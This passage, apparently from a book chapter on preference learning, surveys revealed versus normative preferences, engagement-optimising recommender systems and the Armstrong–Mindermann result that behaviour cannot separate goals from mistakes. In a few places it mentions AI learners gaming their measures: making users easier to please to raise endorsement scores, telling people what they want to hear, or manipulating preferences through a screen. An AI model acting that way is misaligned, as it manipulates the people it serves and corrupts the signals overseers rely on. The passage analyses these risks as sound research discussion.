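Read and van Leeuwen found something similar with snacks. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects many more such results. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Their preferences also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate each one or put a price on it.

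Choosing can also change what people like. They often value an option more after taking it and less after rejecting it. However, Kanwal and Tran note that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain, which suggests a limit to the sceptical view. Someone who has drunk tea every day for thirty years probably does not invent the preference each morning. The mug results also don't suggest that people would have accepted any price. Still, reflection could reveal what such a person really wants only where a preference already exists.

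### The same dispute in economics

Economists who accept that people make mistakes have had a parallel argument about how to measure welfare. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) separate revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent the person's actual interests. They name five warning signs that the two may differ: the person accepted a default without actively choosing, the problem was complex, they had little experience of it, someone marketed an option to them, or the benefits and drawbacks came at different times.

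Defaults can have a very large effect on what people do. Four companies changed how employees joined their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan at the same point. A learner that took enrolment as a sign of wanting to save would reach opposite conclusions about very similar employees.

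Even one person can be inconsistent, depending on when they choose. In an example adapted from a calculation by Beshears and colleagues, someone counts everything after today at half its value. Filling in a tedious form takes 4 points of effort and brings 6 points of benefit the next day. A week ahead, the form is worth (6 ÷ 2) − (4 ÷ 2) = 1 point, so they plan to do it. On the day, the effort counts in full and the form is worth (6 ÷ 2) − 4 = −1 point, so they put it off.

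Beshears and colleagues suggest six ways to estimate normative preferences, including making people choose actively and asking them what they prefer. The most technical way is to fit a model of behaviour that includes the suspected errors, and then keep only the parts that count as legitimate preferences. An economist might keep a worker's attitude to risk and discard their impatience. The economist can estimate from the data how impatient the worker is, but must use their own judgement to call that impatience a fault.

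In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid such judgements by not looking for underlying preferences. Their rule is roughly that x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the options are presented. Suppose someone values a mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, and at $7.12 when selling it. In both situations they would take the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug, so the rule ranks the mug above $2 and below $10. They would choose $5 over the mug but wouldn't sell the mug for $5, so the rule doesn't rank those two.

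The rule never ranks options in a loop. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x, and someone offered the person all three. They could not choose y, because x is available, or z, because y is, or x, because z is. They would have to choose nothing, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something.

When choices conflict a lot, the rule leaves many questions open, so Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to exclude choices that people make in bad conditions. Their test is whether the person understood what they were choosing from. For example, American visitors to the UK often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be run over, so an economist can ignore that choice and consider what the same people do when they are paying attention to the traffic. Evidence of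 a misunderstanding can come from a test of the person's knowledge or even a brain scan, but the ranking of options still has to come from choices they made in better conditions.

This works well for a pedestrian who overlooks a car and less well for the person with the form, who fully understands the options on both days. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation cannot affect it, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate what a thing is worth only when it is in front of them. Asking the person beforehand which choice should count doesn't settle the question, since the answer is another choice made in advance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices about choices lead to a regress with no natural stopping point. Frankfurt's version of reflective preference has the same problem if the only argument for a higher-order desire is that the person would choose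 to be guided by it.

### Is there a rational self under the errors?

Infante and colleagues object to the general project of preference purification, their term for recovering the preferences people would have without their errors. They think it assumes an *inner rational agent*, a perfect reasoner with consistent preferences trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. Economists use the shell to explain departures from rational choice, but they give no psychological account of how the agent inside reasons or why its reasoning would produce a complete set of preferences.

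The main example is Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. The manager wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's real preference. That preference might be what Joe would choose if he were SuperReasoner, an imagined person with Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how it would affect his health. Those facts may not determine whether cake or fruit is better for Joe overall, because he may have no fixed way of weighing pleasure against health. In that case, SuperReasoner would still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and taking it would not be an error of reasoning.

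One reply is that a rational person would notice the inconsistency and resolve it. The statistician Leonard Savage did this with two pairs of gambles, which can all be described with the same hundred lottery tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

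Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only the first eleven tickets matter. On those tickets, the choice between gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between gambles 3 and 4. Savage decided that his two preferences were inconsistent and reversed his preference for gamble 4 over gamble 3.

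Reflection changed Savage's preferences, but the rule he followed requires only that his two choices be consistent, so someone else could have kept gamble 4 and switched to gamble 2. Infante and colleagues make the same point about Joe. If rationality required SuperReasoner to have a fixed preference between cake and fruit, SuperReasoner might have to make one up, and it would hardly be one Joe had all along.

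Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification need not assume an inner rational agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can use structural rationality as a standard for Joe's preferences without supposing that he has a perfect reasoner inside him. This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. But if several consistent sets of preferences are equally close to Joe's current ones, the standard does not select one of them, so the cafeteria manager still doesn't know where to put the cake.

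### What a learner could still aim at

If Infante and colleagues are right, a learner can still correct mistakes about facts, such as which tariff is cheaper or that Fred's diamond is in box B. These facts don't depend on anyone's deeper psychology. The learner can also rely on a person's choices where they stay the same across different presentations, as Bernheim and Rangel propose. In both cases it can do better than the person sometimes does, without having to find a hidden self.

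In the remaining cases, it could describe the options and let the person decide. But it can't always avoid influencing the result, because something has to go at the front of the counter. If the manager puts the fruit there because fruit is healthier, that may be a good decision, but it is based on Joe's health, and saying that Joe really wanted the fruit would be a misleading way to justify it.

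Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should aim to govern their influence on how people's preferences develop. They want the resulting changes to be coherent, free of manipulation, based on accurate beliefs, and endorsed by people on reflection. The last condition has some of the same problems as reflective preference, since a system that influences what people want may also influence what they endorse. A learner scored on that endorsement could improve its score by making people easier to please.

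A more modest aim would be to help people make up their minds and then treat the result as a decision. On a Sunday, Joe might look back at what he has eaten all month and decide that he wants fruit on weekdays. The cafeteria could then put the fruit in front of him on Monday without assuming that he had secretly preferred it before. Bernheim and Rangel's regress still applies, because no further choice can prove that Joe's decision on Sunday should overrule what he chooses on Monday. But the learner would be relying on a decision that Joe has made and could change.

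## When predicting choices fails to serve people

The cafeteria manager has to choose one arrangement of cake and fruit for everybody, but a recommendation system, the program that picks the next post or video on a social media site, can change what it offers each user after every item. Such systems learn mainly from *engagement*, meaning what people click on, like, reply to or keep watching. They predict engagement well, yet many users seem to regret the time they spend on the site.

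*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even a company that only wants to make its users happy can make them worse off if it treats engagement as a measure of happiness. The paper sets aside the more obvious explanation for such harm, that companies earn money from attention whether or not it does users any good.

### Potato chips and salad

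Suppose a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could more safely assume they wanted more.

The model of Kleinberg and colleagues divides the user into two processes. The impulsive one reacts to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective process decides whether to stay. The reflective process also decides whether to visit the site at all, based on what a visit is usually worth. Benefit in this model means benefit as the reflective process counts it. Four numbers describe a visit:

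- v is the average value of an item while the reflective process is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective process still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive process, which the researchers call its *moreishness*.

At first the user gains v − W from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the user has had enough but stays until an item fails to hook them. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes W. Adding the two phases gives:

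Expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. In the following cases, a video is worth 2 points and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Videos on offer | p | q | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
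| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |

The company observes the number of videos but not the benefit, so it can't distinguish the last two cases. If it keeps increasing the videos' moreishness, engagement will rise until p reaches 5/6, when the user watches ten videos per visit and gets no benefit. Beyond that point the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with exactly zero benefit. This would explain why some of a site's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

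Moreishness can also come with higher quality. Suppose a video's value rises with its moreishness, from 2 points at p = 0 towards 2.8 at p = 1. The benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero by about p = 0.9. More engagement therefore goes with a larger benefit at first, but with a smaller one as p rises further.

The company could instead check whether people come back, since the reflective process makes that decision. But the user returns in all four cases in the table, so a return visit shows only that the benefit is not negative.

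The model assumes that the reflective process is right about what is good for the user. Critics of reflective preference would dispute this. Someone who watches four more silly videos than they planned may have needed to rest.

### The state of mind behind an act

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes the general difficulty. An *inversion problem* arises when a learner's target is a mental state that its data do not include, so it has to work backwards from behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine's sonar records how long sound takes to return, and the crew needs a physical model of how sound travels through water to turn those times into distances. A learner similarly needs a psychological model to turn clicks into preferences, but this is easier to overlook because a click seems to need no interpretation.

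Their main example is a "smart" pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has limited the habit by buying only a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces them with large bags, which the owner also eats. Its predictions are accurate, but the owner is eating more Doritos than they want to, and more data would not correct this systematic error.

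A psychological model has to account for how automatic each act was. Automatic behaviour is often sensible, and with enough practice in a predictable setting it can be better than careful thought. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a preference as what someone would choose deliberately, and automatic behaviour is weaker evidence of that. They concede that nobody can hope to measure people's "true preferences".

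Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook algorithms: Feed, which ranks posts by a user's friends, and the algorithm that suggests new friends. In the United States, Feed ranked posts by friends of a different race lower, even after the researchers allowed for the user's interest in the content. In India, it did the same to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. When asked, users valued posts from both groups about equally. The algorithm that suggests friends did not show this pattern, perhaps because people seem to choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment, which supports this explanation.

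Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing acts that differ in how automatic they are. If a kind of post attracts many clicks but few people read to the end, the clicks probably overstate how much people like it. A company could also survey a small sample of users and apply the results to similar users and posts. Neither method fully reveals people's deliberate preferences. Even the least automatic act on record may be partly automatic, and inferring a deliberate preference from it requires an assumption about how bias changes as people think harder.

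A partial correction can still help. People tend to click on the top search results even when a lower one is better. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking people's eye movements, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for it.

### Two audits of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. They needed the second set because people who see angry tweets may have chosen to follow angry people. Participants saw all the tweets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

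Overall, readers rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the other set. These tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the algorithm's selection made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

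The audit does not show that engagement is useless as a guide to what people want. The clearest conflict was over politics, and even there ratings differed only modestly. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

A later audit of X (formerly Twitter) gives a clue about where the conflict comes from. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against their values (−0.15). A second study found the same mismatch for Democrats but a very slight match for Republicans.

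The posts people shared matched their values fairly well, with correlations of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. For the posts they replied to, the correlations were near zero, at −0.07 and 0.06. People often reply to argue, yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

This complicates the advice to trust the less automatic acts. It takes more thought to write an angry reply than to press a button, but the reply is worse evidence that someone wants more of the same. A learner therefore needs to know what an act was for as well as how automatic it was. The finding is tentative, because only 149 participants supplied the data on personal engagement, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test. People may also want to read things that don't express their own values.

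### Ranking by what people endorse

The most direct alternative is to train a system on what people say they would ideally like to see. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, 2023). They used the answers to build one model of each kind of preference. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants either a recommendation from one of the models or a random article.

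The two models recommended different articles for 2,504 of these people. Among them, 52% of those offered the "actual" article chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read their article and rate it on seven-point scales.

| Average rating after reading | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Feeling better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
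| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People who received the ideal recommendation were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. The ideal-preference model did better when people judged whether they had benefited, but the actual-preference model did better on enjoyment. Reading one compulsory article in a survey is also very different from using such a service every day.

More recently, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, re-ranked people's real X feeds according to values the users held strongly. When 141 participants saw the re-ranked feed next to the ordinary one, they correctly identified it in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, with 250 people, the feeds became harder to recognise as users combined more values. These experiments show that a system can turn stated values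 into a noticeably different feed, but they did not test whether anyone was better off with it.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension, also called Compass, that helps people work out what they want while they scroll through YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension might suggest that they want to avoid such clips. It then steers the feed by simulating engagement with videos that match the person's preferences, and it adds and removes some videos itself. In a ten-day study with 15 people, 49.3% of the videos in Compass users' feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20.3% for a group who had to state their preferences and start each adjustment of the feed themselves. Compass users also spent 58.7% of their viewing time on videos they wanted, compared with 21.0% for the other group.

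That suggests people will watch what they endorse if it is in front of them. But 15 people is a very small sample, and Compass helped form the preferences it was then judged by, a problem Kanwal and Tran's proposal also faces.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives promoted content the researchers considered constructive, such as posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. The trial did not test ranking by endorsement. Hostility between the parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, but users reported slightly worse experiences on the sites. A feed can therefore do some good for society without giving its users more of what they want.

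### When stated preferences are biased too

People click on impulse, but their statements may also be a poor guide to what they want, because they like to think well of themselves. The ideal-preference model of Khambatta and colleagues was more likely to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Someone might ask for finance tips because they want to be the kind of person who reads them, and then say the time was well spent for the same reason. The experiment could not rule this out, because its measures of benefit were also self-reported. But participants did admit to enjoying the ideal-preference model's articles less, so they were not simply praising whatever sounded respectable.

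The Twitter audit has more direct evidence of a bias in stated preferences. Milli and colleagues built an alternative timeline for each participant from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's timeline, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline.

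On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences would show people less content from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference. People may also be more embarrassed to admit to a racial preference than a political one. The Twitter result may also reflect the limited choice of tweets. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them, and there may have been few polite ones from the other side.

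Neither source is reliable enough to be the standard by itself, but they tend to go wrong for different reasons, so a learner can be more confident when they agree. The Doritos eater said they wanted to eat less, and they also bought small bags when no open bag was in front of them. A pantry that tracked that purchase, as well as what disappeared from the shelf, would have had good reason to keep buying small bags.

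### The effort of steering a feed

Users could also correct a learner themselves by ignoring what they don't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In one example, someone wants calm music while they work but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Once one of the singer's songs starts, they listen for longer, so a service that maximises listening time has a reason to recommend the singer.

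Suppose calm music is worth 10 points each time and the singer is worth 8. The listener can accept the singer every time, or refuse once, get nothing, and receive calm music from then on. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is less than 1, the totals are:

Always accept: 8 / (1 − γ)

Refuse once: 10γ / (1 − γ)

Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali measures foresight by an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than 5 rounds. In general, the horizon must exceed the value of the better item divided by the difference between the two values. If the singer were worth 9, the listener would need a horizon of more than 10 rounds. A listener with a shorter horizon than required accepts the singer every time, so the service never gets evidence of what they would have preferred.

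This threshold applies when other users' behaviour makes the singer the service's default choice by a wide margin. Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can lower the threshold. If the click takes 1 point from the listener and calm music holds them half as long as the singer does, the required horizon falls from 5 rounds to [10 − (8 × 0.5 − 1)] / (10 − 8) = 3.5. The click helps because the listener can show what they want and still listen to the singer some of the time.

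Steering is probably harder for real users than it is in the model, which assumes that they know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the service has already learned their strategy. In the Compass study, people in the comparison group could realign their feeds whenever they liked, but did so less than twice each on average. Some forgot that the system was there.

Outside attempts to change people's behaviour can also mislead a system that learns from that behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommendation system learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended.

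### Inferring motives from many acts

Another way to reduce the burden on users is to look for the reasons behind their behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to connect observations of what someone does on a computer over several days. The model sorts these observations into overlapping groups and suggests a motive for each group. It then groups the suggested motives in the same way to reach broader conclusions that draw on more of the person's behaviour.

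One of their examples is a student who has a chatbot do her homework. A system that only predicts behaviour would offer to do the next assignment too. A system that also took into account her interest in research and her many overlapping deadlines might infer that she wants to learn but has no time, and block out study time in her calendar.

In a test with 174 ratings, the inferred motives scored 1.17 for depth on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.37 for an existing method's output. They scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. Zhao and colleagues then observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and had an AI agent propose ways to help them. Proposals based on the inferred motives were significantly better at addressing people's underlying needs, and just as useful for the immediate task.

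These are encouraging results from a small study, but ratings are a weak test of whether a motive is real. A convincing explanation of someone's behaviour can be wrong, and people may reject a correct one that they find unflattering. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the inferred motive depends on which behaviours the model groups together. Someone juggling administrative tasks looks overcommitted if the model groups this with their volunteering for extra work, but looks like a procrastinator if it groups it with their unfinished high-priority projects. An overcommitted person might welcome help with the admin, while a procrastinator might be better off if the agent left the admin alone and opened the project.

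## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

If four days of screen recordings can't show whether someone is overcommitted or procrastinating, more data may not either. The AI researcher Paul Christiano posed a version of the problem with no limit on data. In it, we have a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, including situations that will never arise, and a computer with unlimited power to analyse it. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem*, because a real learner faces the same task with far less information, and he considers it wide open.

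The table is the person's complete policy, so a learner could use it to imitate the person perfectly, mistakes included. To choose better than the person by the person's own goals, which is the standard this section uses, the learner has to decide which entries are mistakes. Accuracy in predicting the person's choices can't guide that decision, because two error models can disagree about every mistake the person makes and still both reproduce the whole table.

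Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, where people behave more or less rationally, but not for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, and few people would want a learner to pursue that for them.

### The theorem and its proof

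Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this difficulty by proving that any behaviour is compatible with any goals. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Any reward function R is compatible with an observed policy π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Then p(R) = π for every R. For example, if someone's planner makes tea every morning regardless of what they want, they may want tea, coffee, or something unrelated.

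This ambiguity goes further than the one Ng and Russell found, which arises even when the learner knows that the person behaves optimally. In that case, the learner can rule out many reward functions by watching the person in enough different environments. Some ambiguity always remains, but it can be as harmless as doubling every reward, which doesn't change which option is best. When the learner doesn't know the planner, new environments may not help, because a planner that ignores goals can match the person's behaviour in all of them.

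The same gap appears in the Bayesian calculation. To work out how well a reward function explains a policy, the learner has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The last factor is the probability the learner assigns to each planner before seeing any behaviour. Without it, the learner cannot calculate the left-hand side. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Here the policy corresponds to what is and the reward function to what ought to be.

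### Five explanations of one policy

Suppose the colleague in the office kitchen knows the tea drinker's exact policy, which is to make tea when fully awake and coffee when half asleep. A sensible explanation is that the tea drinker wants tea and reaches for the wrong tin when sleepy. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three other explanations from the policy alone.

- *No goals and fixed habits.* Every outcome scores zero, and the planner just carries out the routine.
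- *A goal of doing exactly what was done.* In each situation, whatever the person does scores 1 and everything else scores 0. The planner picks the highest score every time.
- *The opposite goal, pursued perversely.* Whatever the person does scores −1 and everything else scores 0. The planner picks the lowest score every time.

They also point out that anyone can invert an explanation by reversing both the goals and the planner. Inverting the sensible explanation gives a person who wants coffee, correctly chooses it when half asleep, and mistakenly has tea whenever they are awake.

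All five explanations predict the same drink every morning, but they lead to different advice for a colleague who wants to serve the person's goals.

| Explanation | Serve when awake | Serve when half asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Wants tea, slips when sleepy | Tea | Tea |
| No goals, fixed habits | Either | Either |
| Wants exactly what they do | Tea | Coffee |
| Wants the opposite of what they do | Coffee | Tea |
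| Wants coffee, slips when awake | Coffee | Coffee |

Every possible way of serving the two drinks is in the table, so the colleague could justify any of them.

### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would reject the odder explanations as contrived. Scientists avoid contrived theories by preferring simple ones, and a learner could try the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple an explanation is by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

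Applying a fitting explanation's planner to its reward function reproduces the policy, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few extra instructions, such as "score everything zero and run the policy", can turn that program into any of the three constructed explanations. All three are therefore close to the minimum length. Reversing an explanation also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person who wants tea from one who wants coffee.

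Other measures of simplicity don't fix this. A rule that favours simple reward functions will favour the fixed-habits explanation, whose reward function is zero everywhere, and one that favours simple planners will favour the explanation that the person's goal was to do exactly what they did. Penalising slow programs doesn't count against fixed habits, because they take no longer to run than the policy itself. A learner could ban the three explanations, but hybrids would remain, such as a person who follows fixed habits on weekdays and at weekends wants to do exactly what they do.

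Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the contrived ones. Their main reason is that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include the strength of the effect for each product. An explanation based on fixed habits needs no such numbers, because under it nothing the person does is a mistake.

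A good objection to this conjecture is that, because human behaviour is so complicated, the shortest program for a person's policy might work by representing their real goals and limitations. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as possible, and the contrived ones would be slightly longer because they would contain it plus some extra instructions. The conjecture's reasoning also seems to imply that simplicity could not guide physicists, since someone could "explain" the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens. Yet physicists do very well by looking for simple laws.

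The objection shows that the conjecture is unproven, but it gives the sensible explanation only a narrow advantage. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit in its program, so ten extra digits would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it. But switching to another programming language can easily add or remove ten digits, and nobody has found a principled way to choose the language. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because predicting every experiment, including those that nobody will ever run, would achieve most of what physics is for. A learner with the complete policy table can already predict everything the person would do, but those predictions don't determine which drink it should make.

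### The worst case

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much a learner could lose if it makes no assumptions about the planner. Whatever the learner does, there is some reward function for which its reward shortfall is at least half of the largest shortfall possible:

largest shortfall of this learner, over all R ≥ ½ × largest shortfall of any learner, over all R

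Suppose each drink can score anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible shortfall is 2 points, when the learner serves a drink worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A learner that always serves tea risks that full shortfall. One that tosses a coin falls short by at most 1 point on average, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller average shortfall.

This is a worst-case bound, and it covers reward functions that no real person has. A learner that serves tea to someone who usually chooses tea will probably do fine. But that prediction depends on beliefs about which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs *normative assumptions*, and a learner cannot get them from observation alone.

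These assumptions matter most when the learner can influence the person. Suppose the office installs a screen that constantly pressures people to buy cocoa, and the tea drinker now buys it every day. They may want cocoa whenever the screen is on, or they may still want tea and the screen has overridden their preference. Their policy is the same in both cases, since it includes what they do under pressure. A learner that controls the screen therefore needs a normative assumption to tell whether it is informing people or manipulating them.

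### When the person misperceives the results

A learner that only observes behaviour may be unable to tell a person's goals from their mistakes, even if it knows exactly how the person turns beliefs into choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a person who learns from experience but may misperceive the results.

Suppose someone has lunch every day at one of two cafés and cares only whether the meal is good. Each day they use their current beliefs to randomly draw a plausible chance of a good meal for each café, then go to the one with the higher draw. With this method, called Thompson sampling, they try both cafés while they are unsure and settle on the better one as they learn.

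Now suppose they misjudge some meals. A good meal seems good to them with probability u, and a bad meal seems good with probability v. If a café serves a good meal with probability μ, the chance that a meal there seems good is:

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Take u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, with true success rates of 0.5 and 0.2:

Café A: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

Café B: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42

An unbiased person in a town where the cafés really serve good meals 60% and 42% of the time would behave exactly the same way. Both people start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to choose café A on the first day. Whichever café they choose, they are equally likely to think the meal was good. Their beliefs are therefore equally likely to change in any given way, so they are also equally likely to choose café A on the second day. The same reasoning applies to every later day.

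An observer who sees only where the person eats can therefore do no better than guess whether that person is biased. In simulations with up to 800 choices, two standard machine-learning classifiers and the best possible statistical rule were each correct about 50% of the time.

How much harm this does depends on the distortion. The apparent gap between the cafés is the true gap multiplied by u − v, so here a true gap of 0.3 appears as 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Café A still looks better, so a learner that recommends whichever café the person comes to favour makes the right choice. Biechy and colleagues also simulate a distortion with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, which would make café A seem good 55% of the time and café B 70%. The person would come to favour the café with worse food, and a learner that took this as a preference would repeat the mistake.

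The theorem also requires that the observer never sees the meals. When Biechy and colleagues simulated an observer that could see the actual outcomes, it learned who was biased. They exclude this information because deployed systems often cannot observe outcomes. They also exclude what the person reports, since a system that relies on those reports may learn to tell people what they want to hear.

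### Testing for confirmation bias

Unlike the café-goer's distortion, which stays the same whatever they believe, confirmation bias depends on beliefs. The more convinced someone is that a café is good, the more often they will see a bad meal there as a good one. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person can get stuck with an inferior option for ever. In a simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

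The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. If an observer makes the favoured café serve several bad meals in a row, an unbiased person will give up on it, while someone with a strong confirmation bias will keep going there. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of forced failures can identify the bias as reliably as the observer wants, provided the person is already confident enough in the option and the model of the bias is correct. In simulations of a strong bias, the observer could clearly tell biased from unbiased people after 16 rounds if it also dictated their choices, and after 27 if it had to wait for them to choose the option themselves.

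The test can fail for a fixed distortion. Suppose v = 0, so that bad meals always seem bad but some good meals seem bad too. A forced failure then looks bad to both the biased person and the unbiased person who behaves like them, so their behaviour remains identical. With v = 0.3, the biased person would mistake about three in ten forced failures for good meals, while the unbiased one would recognise them all as bad. Their behaviour should then diverge, but Biechy and colleagues do not work out how quickly.

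They also leave open whether an observer could identify confirmation bias just by watching. In their proof that watching is not enough, an unbiased person in another town makes exactly the same choices as the biased one. The proof works only because the distortion never changes. Confirmation bias changes with the person's beliefs, so an exact match may not exist.

None of this is ready to use on people. Biechy and colleagues tested simulated users and language models, and they note that sixteen failures in a row would drive most real users away. They would also ban systems from fabricating results. A more acceptable version might give people real evidence that could change their minds, with their consent and when little is at stake.

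### Replies that supply assumptions

If someone puts salt in their tea and pulls a face, nobody concludes that they wanted salty tea. People make such judgements constantly and usually agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. This agreement among observers is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it shows that usable assumptions exist, which a learner might be able to adopt.

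People agree less in difficult cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational response to gambles like the ones that made Savage change his mind, and some reversed their answers after hearing an argument. A learner that adopted people's assumptions would have to choose whose to use and when to ask them.

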